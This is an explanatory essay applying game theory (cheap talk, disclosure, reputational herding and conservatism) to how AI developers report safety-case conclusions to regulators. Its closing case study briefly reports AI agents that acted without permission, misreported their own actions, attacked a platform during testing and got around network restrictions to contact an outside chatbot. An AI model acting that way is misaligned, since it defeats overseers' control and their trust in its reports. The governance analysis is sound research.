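# How reputation and optimism shape the safety conclusions that AI developers report to regulators

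## Safety cases and the basic reporting problem

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also judge whether those systems are safe. Since 2024, researchers, governments and several of these companies have taken an interest in presenting that judgement as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries have relied on safety cases for decades, and a regulator or board typically reads one before deciding whether a project may go ahead.

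An AI developer that writes a safety case gains when the regulator accepts a favourable conclusion. It also has reason to care how people will judge its competence and honesty once events have shown whether the conclusion was right, and it may sincerely believe its system is safer than the evidence warrants. How far the regulator can rely on the safety case depends on how these influences combine. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a general version of this problem, in which one party knows more, another makes the decision, and the two want different things.

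### What a safety case contains

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other sectors adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had until then mostly meant following fixed rules of product design, and that critics objected that these rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its system as a whole. Safety cases moved the burden of proof to the company, which has to argue against the reader's starting assumption that the system is unsafe.

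Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a ceiling on the probability of a disaster. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and with what safeguards. Test results alone are not a safety case, because they come without an argument that they are sufficient. A developer's safety framework is a separate, company-wide policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. A safety case covers a single system, and its author must also defend the framework's thresholds by arguing that a system below them is safe to release.

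Buhl and colleagues, for example, sketch a safety case for an AI system open to anyone with a free online account. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and they set the limit of acceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They support the claim with an inability argument: the system is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tries. The argument has a sub-claim for each capability "red line". One sub-claim might be that the system cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another that it cannot carry out a major cyber-attack unaided. The supporting evidence includes an evaluation report with its methods and scripts, the findings of outside red-teamers (testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour), and a record of the expert consultation that settled where the red lines should lie.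 The scope allows a margin for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the system. Once the system's capabilities exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

No test can directly measure a probability of one in ten million. Someone has to judge whether failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability justify so small a number, and the developer makes that judgment first. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would suffice for a real system. They also acknowledge an older criticism that safety cases can create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, although most practitioners think it does.

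In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start building the safety case with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have mostly borrowed the name for a justification that developers write once the system exists, based mainly on testers having found nothing wrong. This can lead to what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its author had already decided.

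### Who writes it, who reads it and what they decide

Safety cases support "go/no go" decisions about whether to build, buy, license or release something. In the usual sequence that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator receives it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

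At AI companies, the readers of safety cases are still mainly internal. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under the guidelines, a second staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and each senior reviewer holds a veto, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. The guidelines don't cover the release of a model, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*; they apply only to training. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had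 introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Governments receive some of this material. California requires large developers to send a state office summaries of certain risk assessments, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but receiving a summary does not amount to approving a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation, is not a regulator. Developers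 told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new regulator with the power to delay or prohibit a release.

For frontier AI in Britain, a regulator who approves or rejects safety cases has been proposed but does not exist. Imagining one is still a useful simplification, because a board committee that decides whether a training run may continue faces much the same problem. The committee also belongs to the organisation whose work it is judging.

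### From the state to the outcome

Economists model such a situation as a short sequence of moves. In the simplest version, described in *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007), chance picks a fact about the world, a sender learns it and sends a message to a receiver, and the receiver acts. A model of safety reporting needs two more steps.

The state is whether the system is in fact safe enough, which nobody knows for certain when the developer writes its safety case. The developer runs tests and obtains a signal, which is private evidence that points towards or away from safety and is sometimes wrong. The developer's own choices shape that signal. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers decide when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation. The developer then sends the regulator a report, meaning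 the conclusion of the safety case, which may differ from the signal. The regulator gives a verdict. Later events, called the outcome, may show whether the report was right.

The following example illustrates the sequence with invented figures. Suppose that a new system is safe with probability 0.70. Half of all developers are competent and judge correctly whether a system is safe 90% of the time. The other half are weaker and judge correctly 60% of the time. Both rates are the same for safe and unsafe systems. Neither the developers nor the regulator know which developers are competent, so they all use the average accuracy of 75%. The regulator approves a system if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.80. This threshold suits a regulator who considers approving an unsafe system four times as bad as refusing a safe one.

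Among 1,000 such systems, the tests would on average come out as follows.

| | Favourable signal | Adverse signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is safe | 525 | 175 | 700 |
| System is unsafe | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule is the method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Take all the cases in which that evidence would turn up, and ask in what share of them the claim is true. If developers report their signals honestly, 600 systems in the table receive a favourable report and 525 of those are safe. As a formula:

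P(safe | favourable) = (0.70 × 0.75) / (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25) = 0.525 / 0.60 = 0.875

Of the 400 systems that receive an adverse report, 175 are safe, a probability of about 0.44. Without a report, the regulator would keep its estimate at 0.70 and refuse approval. An honest favourable report raises the probability above the approval threshold and an honest adverse one lowers it far below, so the regulator's decision depends on the report. Even with honest reporting, one in eight approved systems is unsafe because the tests are imperfect.

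### Why honesty is not automatic

The calculation assumes that developers report what they found. Whether they would is a question about equilibrium, a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, in an equilibrium between a sender and a receiver, the sender's messages are the best available given how the receiver responds, the receiver's actions are the best available given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Because of the last condition, the regulator interprets a report based on how developers actually behave, rather than taking its wording at face value. An equilibrium is truthful if the developer does best by reporting its signal when the regulator expects it to.

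If a developer wants only approval and the regulator believes every report, the developer will send a favourable report even after an adverse signal, because an honest one would bring refusal. When every developer does this, all 1,000 systems arrive with favourable reports, though only 700 are safe. A regulator who understands this puts the probability that any given system is safe back at 0.70 and refuses them all, whereas honest reporting would have won approval for 600.

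The regulator could tolerate some slant. If developers turned three in ten of their adverse signals into favourable reports, a favourable report would still imply a probability of safety just above 0.80. At one in three, the probability would fall slightly below 0.80 and approval would stop. But a developer that cares only about approval has no reason to stop at three in ten. It will always choose the report most likely to win approval, so in equilibrium every report that developers send must have the same chance of success. The regulator's beliefs must also average 0.70 across those reports, so at least one report must leave it below the threshold and lead to refusal. Because all the reports have the same chance, they must all lead to refusal. This hurts the developer too, and it would commit to honest reporting in advance if it could.

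### Say anything, withhold, or choose the test

That result depends on what the developer can do. In slides for a talk on experiments with these models, Frechette (2017) classifies them by whether the receiver can verify a message and whether the sender can commit in advance to a way of communicating. These criteria separate cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and persuasion. AISI's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists the same three as ways to study what an AI model will choose to reveal. They apply equally well to a company that reports on its model.

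In cheap talk the sender can say anything. Messages cost nothing, the receiver cannot check them, and the sender has made no binding promise. The founding result comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, who studied two parties whose interests overlap without coinciding. The sender observes a number on a scale. Both parties want a higher action when the number is higher, but the sender always wants the action somewhat higher than the receiver does. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the scale splits into intervals, and the sender in effect reveals only which interval the number lies in. When the parties settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better the more closely their preferences agree. As interests diverge, communication gets coarser. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic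 Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

Their best-known special case shows how the coarsening works. Suppose the safety of a system can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The regulator wants to grant access exactly as broad as the system is safe, the developer wants access broader by 0.1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. Then at most two distinct reports can be informative, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The regulator responds by granting access at the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose system has a safety of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so it is indifferent. Developers with safer systems prefer the higher report, and those with less safe systems prefer the lower. Any finer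 set of categories would tempt some developers to claim the next one up. If the developer wants access broader by only 0.05, three categories become possible, with divisions near 0.13 and 0.47. If the difference is 0.25 or more, the regulator can learn nothing from the report. The highest category is always the widest in this model, so the most favourable claim is also the least precise. An uninformative equilibrium also exists at every level of disagreement, because a developer has no reason to make its reports informative if the regulator ignores them.

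Under verifiable disclosure, the developer may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In the numerical example, developers with favourable results would show them, so the regulator would conclude that a silent developer had an unfavourable result and put its system at 0.44. A developer would gain nothing by staying silent, so all results would be disclosed. Economists call this unravelling. It requires the regulator to know that the developer has a result.

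Under persuasion, the developer instead chooses the test before anyone knows the result and commits to letting the regulator see the result, whatever it is. The developer can design the test to favour itself, so it does not need to lie or withhold anything.

In corporate reporting, whether it is reasonable to assume truthful disclosure depends on the kind of statement. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) treat it as a fair assumption for the notices of major events that American companies file with their regulator, which others can partly verify. The assumption is less safe for management's earnings forecasts, because a legal safe harbour reduces the liability for getting them wrong. A safety case contains both kinds of statement. An outsider with access to the model and the evaluation scripts can rerun a test and compare the scores, but the conclusion that those scores show the risk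 is acceptable is much closer to a forecast.

Kartik argued in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) that most real reporting falls between the extremes. In his model, the deterrent to lying grows with the size of the lie, whether it comes from audits, the labour of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria he studied, almost every sender overstates the truth. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so it is not systematically fooled, but a sender who reported truthfully would look worse than it is. Reports approach the truth as the deterrent becomes very strong, and more senders give the same reports at the top of the scale as it weakens towards zero.

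Kartik gives the example of a stock analyst, whose firm may profit from an upbeat recommendation but who can also gain a reputation from accurate ones. AI developers have a similar interest in appearing competent, and the numerical example shows how large it is. A truthful favourable report would raise the probability of safety to about 0.95 if the regulator knew the developer to be competent, but only to 0.78 if it knew the developer to be weaker, in which case the regulator would refuse.

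## Reputation as a reason to report honestly

A developer that cares only about approval cannot convince the regulator of anything, even when its system is safe. But most developers expect to submit another system later, and they will need the regulator to believe them again. If later events can expose a false report, even a selfish developer has a reason to tell the truth now.

### Credibility as an asset

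Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. In the model, people can show that they are reliable only through their actions, and they become credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. Applied to safety cases, the theory suggests that a regulator that cannot punish false reports could still get honest ones, as long as the developer has enough future business to protect.

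Reputation can give a developer a reason to report honestly even if its motives are not good. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes early models with two kinds of adviser, one that always told the truth and one whose interests were opposed to the listener's. The second kind still told the truth some of the time, to build a reputation it could exploit later. Morris names two benefits of judging advisers on their record. Biased advisers slant their advice less (the discipline effect), and the listener gradually learns which kind of adviser it has (the sorting effect).

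In the numerical example, if some developers always report their signals honestly and the rest always send a favourable report, a favourable report justifies approval only if the regulator is at least 69% sure that the developer is honest. Below that level, the developer cannot win approval for any system, even a safe one.

Sobel's theory also describes when someone gains by sacrificing a reputation for honesty. If tests were perfect, an adverse result would mean that the system was certainly unsafe. A dishonest developer could still win approval with a false report, but the outcome would expose the lie and end the developer's credibility. Lying would benefit the developer only if this approval were worth more than all the later ones that its credibility could bring. A developer that expects to release many similar products should therefore tell the truth.

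### When an error may be an honest mistake

Real tests are imperfect, so a favourable report on an unsafe system does not prove that anyone lied. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial insiders and "gurus" who have imperfect information and whose announcements move prices. Because their information is noisy, the public has trouble learning whether an announcement was honest, and opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

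The same thing happens in the numerical example. With tests that are right 75% of the time, an honest developer reports favourably on a quarter of unsafe systems, while a developer that always reports favourably does so on all of them. When an approved system proves unsafe, the odds that its developer is honest therefore fall to a quarter of what they were. A developer that the regulator thought 85% likely to be honest drops to 59% and can no longer win approval. One that started at 95% drops only to 83%, and a second failure brings it down to 54%. A good reputation thus protects a developer after a failure, whether the favourable report was an honest mistake or a lie.

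Noisy tests also make a lie less likely to be exposed, because a system with an adverse signal still has a 44% chance of being safe. For the developer at 85%, a lie therefore puts its credibility at risk with probability 0.56, so it will tell the truth only if its later approvals are worth at least 1.8 times the present one. With perfect tests, they only had to be worth as much as the present one.

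A regulator can look for patterns over many reports, but the patterns emerge slowly. In ten favourable reports, a developer that always reports favourably would be wrong three times on average, and an honest developer would be wrong a little more than once. Chance could easily hide that difference, and a company that submits only a few major systems a year would take years to produce ten favourable reports.

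Adverse reports can establish credibility faster. Morris studied a listener who suspects that some advisers always push in one direction. He proved that whenever advice carries any information, a message against the suspected bias improves the adviser's reputation and a message in line with it harms that reputation, whatever the truth turns out to be. A regulator who suspects developers of leaning towards "safe" should therefore think better of one that reports "unsafe", even before any outcome is known. Morris was mainly concerned with the distortions this reward can cause, but it gives a developer with bad test results another reason to disclose them.

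### How large the incentive is

A developer may care about looking competent as well as honest. Suppose that the regulator in the numerical example expects honest reports and that later events always reveal whether the system was safe. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a developer belongs to the competent half, with 90% accuracy rather than 60%, after a report proves right or wrong:

P(competent | right) = (0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.60) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

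P(competent | wrong) = (0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

An accurate report thus raises the developer's reputation from 0.50 to 0.60, and a mistaken one lowers it to 0.20. After an adverse signal, the system is unsafe with probability 225/400, or 0.5625, so the developer can expect the following:

Honest adverse report: 0.5625 × 0.60 + 0.4375 × 0.20 = 0.425

False favourable report: 0.4375 × 0.60 + 0.5625 × 0.20 = 0.375

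The same calculation for a favourable signal completes the table.

| Signal | Report | Chance that the report proves right | Expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable (honest) | 0.875 | 0.550 |
| Favourable | Adverse (false) | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Adverse | Adverse (honest) | 0.5625 | 0.425 |
| Adverse | Favourable (false) | 0.4375 | 0.375 |

Reporting honestly gives a developer a better reputation than lying, whether the signal is favourable or adverse. A developer that cared only about its reputation would therefore report truthfully, and the regulator would be right to expect this. But the reputational advantage of honesty is only 0.05 after an adverse signal, compared with 0.30 after a favourable one, when the developer doesn't want to lie anyway.

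That small margin has to outweigh the gain from deployment. Suppose that moving from "certainly weak" to "certainly competent" in the eyes of others is worth one unit to the developer. If approval of the system is worth more than 0.05 of a unit, the developer does better by sending a false favourable report. Honest reporting is therefore in the developer's interest only if it values that change in reputation at least twenty times as much as approval.

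The margin is small because an adverse signal makes "unsafe" only slightly more likely than "safe". Everyone started out 70% confident that the system was safe, and a test with 75% accuracy barely overturns that. With a more confident starting point, an adverse report would be more likely to prove wrong than right, and developers would gain reputation by conforming to expectations. Better tests widen the margin considerably. If competent developers judged correctly 99% of the time and weaker ones 80%, the advantage of an honest adverse report would grow from 0.05 to about 0.29. This agrees with Benabou and Laroque's finding that the less noise there is in a developer's information, the more its reputation depends on telling the truth.

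### Media coverage as a soft regulator

These calculations assume that somebody compares reports with outcomes and that the developer suffers if the two don't match. Where regulators lack the power to do this, journalists might do it instead. Two related papers study this idea with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies have been doing better instead of working out the best plan in advance.

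In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues modelled a population of developers and a population of users, with no government regulator. A developer can build a safe product or save money by building an unsafe one. Users either always adopt the product, never adopt it, or follow the recommendations of one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates developers and charges for its work. The other is free, but its recommendations are no better than a coin toss.

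In their main set of parameters, a developer gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product and loses 0.1 by making the product safe. The investigative outlet correctly identifies developers as safe or unsafe 90% of the time. If all users followed it, a safe developer would gain 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 per encounter and an unsafe one 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so developers would do better by making their products safe. This incentive is much stronger than in the safety-case example because an honest adverse report there proves right only 56% of the time.

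Once most products are safe, users stop reading investigative news because they can save its cost and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then exploit them until the news becomes worth paying for again, and the cycle repeats. Coverage also fails altogether if it is too inaccurate or if costs are too high. Cooperation broke down when safety cost a developer more than about 0.25, or when investigative news cost a user more than about 0.35.

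The outcome also depends on the starting mixture of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from 1,172,286 starting mixtures, and 38.6% of them collapsed, ending with only unsafe developers and no adoption. In one pair of runs, a population that began with 50% safe developers settled into the cycle, while one that began with 45% collapsed. In simulations of small populations in which players occasionally tried a strategy at random, the populations recovered even when they started with no safe developers.

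Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added regulators and made the commentators self-interested too. When the commentators always reported accurately on developers, safe development spread without effective regulation, and regulators had little reason to invest in checks of their own. When commentators could choose whether to investigate, they did so only if it paid. In the model, this requires

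(share of users who follow the advice) × (chance that an uninvestigated recommendation is wrong) × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating.

When rewards and penalties were both small, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Journalists therefore need a reputational reason to report accurately before reputation can restrain developers.

Both models concern how developers build their products and include no safety reports, so they support the case for honest reporting only indirectly. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also consider only harm to the product's user and leave out political or commercial bias in the media. Their real examples are cases in which reporters could establish the facts quickly. For instance, the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI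 then removed them. A reporter would have much less to investigate in a claim that a system has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster.

### Two announcements against commercial interest

If reputation works as these theories predict, developers should sometimes publish conclusions that hurt their sales. OpenAI made two announcements in September 2026 that look like examples.

Early that month, it said that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company said that with suitable tools and access, the model could find new security vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without human help. Few companies would describe a product that way if they cared only about avoiding scrutiny.

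However, the designation did not keep Astra off the market, and customers and investors may take a statement that a model is dangerously good at hacking as a recommendation, because it also implies that the model is very capable. The statement is therefore weaker evidence than an admission of poor quality would be. OpenAI also had less freedom to understate the risk than in the simple model, because outsiders were testing Astra. AISI found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software that the targets rely on. A developer that expects such findings has good reason not to contradict them in advance. Its reputation still gives it a reason to report honestly, but that reason depends on the outside tester.

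OpenAI gave up more with the second announcement. On 28 September, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. In some tests it carried on without asking permission or misreported its own actions. Jain described a trade-off, since the model had also improved in some respects. OpenAI made the announcement just before its developer conference, on the day its rival Anthropic launched a new model.

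This admission of poor quality cannot have helped sales. But OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. A release that went wrong would have strengthened the case against OpenAI both in court and in the Senate.

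Recent incidents had made such a failure easy to imagine. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, and on 20 September another agent got around its network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring flagged the second incident after 15 minutes but that the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined calls for the industry to slow down, and the company published proposals for safety cases in training the same day it announced the shelving. Releasing a model with known faults that week would have been hard to explain.

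The decision to shelve the model also has a commercial explanation. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is a poor product, and programmers using it in Codex would probably have noticed within weeks. OpenAI also gave up less than the word "shelved" suggests, because GPT-6 Astra was already out and the company planned to train the new model further for use in later versions. As in the numerical example, reputation should be enough to keep a developer honest when the gain from deployment is small and the chance of exposure is high, and both may have been unusually true here.

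These explanations overlap with reputational concern, since a company that fears a lawsuit or a hearing also fears being judged later. Reputational concern lasts longer, because a developer with future products still has a reputation to protect after a court case ends. The public accounts give no way to tell the two motives apart. A single admission against a developer's own interest also cannot show whether the developer is honest. In the early models that Morris describes, a dishonest adviser also tells the truth while it is building credibility, so a regulator would learn more from what OpenAI reports when a far more valuable release is at stake. The two announcements are also weak evidence of how often developers report against their own interest, because a company that saw similar test results and released its model anyway would have had no reason to announce those results.

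## Reputation as a source of distortion

A developer that wants to look competent benefits when its reports prove right, but the report that matches its test results is not always the one most likely to prove right. In the numerical example, an honest adverse report protected the developer's reputation only slightly better than a false favourable one. If everyone starts out a little more confident in the system, the false report protects its reputation better.

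*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys research on expert advice and distinguishes listeners, who act on the advice, from evaluators, who grade its accuracy. A regulator does both. The distortion described here comes from the grading alone, so we assume for now that the developer does not care whether the regulator approves its system.

### Saying what everyone expects

Let a new system be safe with probability 0.80 instead of 0.70, and leave the rest of the example unchanged. Among 1,000 systems, 350 now give an adverse signal, and 200 of those are safe. A developer with an adverse signal therefore still thinks its system is probably safe, with a probability of 0.57. If the regulator expects honesty, a report that proves right again raises the developer's reputation to 0.60 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.20. The developer can expect the following:

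Honest adverse report: 0.43 × 0.60 + 0.57 × 0.20 = 0.37

False favourable report: 0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.20 = 0.43

The developer reports that the system is safe. It has no commercial motive to do so, and it thinks the system is more likely to be safe than unsafe. But it has withheld evidence that would have led the regulator to refuse approval.

A regulator that foresees this learns nothing from the reports. It keeps its estimate of the probability that a system is safe at 0.80, which just meets its threshold for approval, and approves all 1,000 systems, including 200 unsafe ones. With honest reports, it would have approved 650 systems, 50 of them unsafe, and refused 200 safe ones. If an unsafe approval counts four times as much as a mistaken refusal, the regulator's losses double from 400 to 800.

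When the probability of safety is 0.70, a developer reports honestly if it values its reputation at least twenty times as much as approval. At 0.80, it reports falsely however much it values its reputation, because the desires for reputation and approval both favour the false report. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites a similar result by Pavesi and Scotti (2014), who found that a conflict of interest combined with a concern for one's reputation for ability can make truthful reporting harder.

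David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published the first model of this kind in 1990. Two agents speak in turn, and well-informed agents tend to receive the same signals. The second agent cannot report honestly, because disagreeing with the first would make it look poorly informed. Scharfstein and Stein attributed this mainly to the assumption that well-informed agents' signals agree. In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen dropped that assumption and found that, under very general conditions, experts still do not report honestly. It is enough that the expert wants to seem accurate and that the audience already has an opinion.

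### When honesty survives

A developer that wants only to be right will report whichever state it considers more likely. After an adverse signal, that state is "unsafe" only if

(1 − prior) × 0.75 > prior × 0.25,

where the prior is the probability of safety before any tests. This holds for priors below 0.75. By the same reasoning, a favourable signal makes "safe" the likelier state only if the prior is above 0.25. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium for priors between 0.25 and 0.75. Ottaviani and Sørensen derived the general rule for two signals and two states, in which the upper limit equals the expert's average accuracy and the lower limit is one minus that accuracy. Outside the range, reports carry no information in any equilibrium.

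Better tests widen the range of priors over which developers report honestly. If competent developers judged correctly 99% of the time and weaker ones 80%, that range would run from about 0.1 to 0.9.

This distortion has no fixed direction, unlike the one in Crawford and Sobel's model. A developer that wants to look competent leans towards what people already believe, so it would call a system unsafe after a favourable signal if the prior probability that it was safe were below 0.25. This distortion matters most where bad news would be most surprising. If a company's last several models caused no trouble, people will probably expect the next one to be safe. An adverse result is then more likely than usual to be a false alarm, and a developer that reports it risks looking incompetent.

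Even within the range, developers may not report honestly, because an equilibrium in which reports are uninformative exists at every prior. At a prior of 0.70 there is also a third equilibrium, in which developers report one in nine adverse signals as favourable. The regulator would still approve systems with favourable reports despite this slant.

Developers gain nothing on average from the lost information. Their expected reputation is 0.50 in all these equilibria because the regulator knows how they behave and adjusts for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that nobody benefits in expectation and that the decision-maker typically loses.

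The result weakens if developers know how good their own tests are. At a prior of 0.80, a developer that knew it was competent would put the probability of safety at only 0.31 after an adverse signal. If the regulator took reports at face value, this developer would report the signal honestly, while one that knew it was weaker would still report that the system was safe. An adverse report would then identify its sender as competent, which would tempt weaker developers to send adverse reports too. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, reports always convey some information when experts know their own ability. But they also found that when signals vary continuously instead of taking two values, complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium, even for moderate priors.

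A second opinion can suffer from the same problem. Suppose the prior probability that a system is safe is 0.70, and a first assessor honestly reports that it is safe, which raises the probability to 0.875. A second assessor with the same average accuracy then obtains an adverse signal. The two signals together return the probability to 0.70, and the regulator would refuse approval if it knew both. But the second assessor expects a reputation of 0.48 from agreeing with the first and 0.32 from disagreeing, so it agrees. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) extends this to a long line of experts who hear one another's advice. After a finite number of reports, the shared belief becomes so strong that later experts stop contributing information, even though the experts have not settled the question.

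### When caution protects a reputation

All these calculations assume that the regulator eventually learns whether the system was safe, whatever the developer reported. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast this assumption with an earlier model by Bengt Holmström, in which the expert's choice can determine whether anyone learns the truth. A system refused after an adverse report may never go into use, so the regulator may never learn whether the report was right.

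The economist Georgy Lukyanov and his co-authors have examined what follows. In the model of Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert sees private evidence and recommends either a risky option or a safe one. If the risky option goes ahead, everyone sees it succeed or fail. The safe option produces no such evidence, so the expert's reputation stays where it was. An expert who cares only about reputation recommends the risky option if its confidence is at least

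loss from a failure / (gain from a success + loss from a failure).

In the numerical example, reporting "safe" is the risky recommendation. A success would raise the developer's reputation from 0.50 to 0.60 and a failure would lower it to 0.20, so the developer should report "safe" only if its confidence that the system is safe is at least 0.30 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.75. If its confidence were 0.65, reporting "safe" would give it an expected reputation of 0.46, while reporting "unsafe" would keep its reputation at 0.50. If the outcome were visible after either report, reporting "unsafe" would give it an expected reputation of only 0.34, and it would report "safe" instead.

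That may be too much caution, depending on the regulator's threshold. A regulator with a threshold of 80% would refuse this system anyway. One that oversees a product whose failures do less damage might accept 65%, but it would not learn that the product met its standard.

Lukyanov and Vlasova's main result is that experts with better reputations can be more cautious, if failures hurt a high reputation more relative to what successes add. In the numerical example, which meets this condition, a developer that the regulator considers 20% likely to be competent would need to be 66% confident before reporting "safe", and one at 80% would need to be 84% confident. A commercial reward for success reduces this caution. If a successful release were worth an extra 0.20 to the developer with a reputation of 0.50, its required confidence would fall from 75% to 50%. Excess caution is therefore most likely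 when a developer has much to lose in reputation and little to gain from the product.

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) finds the same caution in an adviser who fully shares the organisation's goals. Its cheapest remedy is to protect the adviser after a failure. This protection goes mostly to advisers who were in doubt, whereas a bonus for success would go mostly to confident advisers who would have recommended the project anyway. A safety regulator would want such a remedy only if developers were holding back systems it wished to approve. The paper also cites Chen (2015), who found that the distortion can reverse, towards too much risk, when advisers know their own ability.

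Hidden outcomes alone do not produce the caution in these models. If developers reported honestly at a prior of 0.80, competent ones would send adverse reports on 26% of systems and weaker ones on 44%. An adverse report is therefore a sign of a weaker developer, even if nobody learns whether it was right. A regulator who reasoned this way would lower the developer's reputation to 0.37, the level an honest developer could expect if outcomes were visible. A false favourable report would still bring a reputation of 0.43, so developers would still conform.

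The incentive reverses to favor honesty only if the regulator draws no conclusion about competence from an adverse report, which then leaves the developer's reputation at 0.50. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that cautious advice has this neutral effect. Lukyanov and colleagues derive it in a model where success and failure are initially equally likely, so able and less able advisers recommend caution equally often. When most systems are safe, an adverse report is neutral only if the regulator chooses to treat it that way.

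In *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, Lukyanov (2025) found that career concerns do not by themselves create caution when safe choices reveal nothing, successes and failures are equally visible, and the value of a career rises in proportion to reputation. This seems to contradict the account above, but he averages over everything the expert might privately know, and on average a risky recommendation leaves reputation unchanged. In the other two models, the expert who is close to indifferent is less confident than the average expert who recommends risk, and so expects to lose reputation.

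Lukyanov also found that making failures more visible reduces caution among highly regarded experts. His example is the Registered Report, a format in which a journal accepts a study before its results are known. In his model, an expert whose failure is not made public gets no career value from the project. That assumption fits a scientist who cannot publish a null result better than it fits a developer, whose reputation would survive a failure that nobody heard about.

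### Competent or unbiased

A regulator may doubt a developer's honesty more than its competence. Morris's *Political Correctness* concerns an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but fears seeming biased. Advising against the conclusion a biased adviser would favor improves the adviser's reputation, so even an honest adviser has a reason to suppress evidence for that conclusion. If the adviser cares enough about its reputation, the listener learns nothing from the advice.

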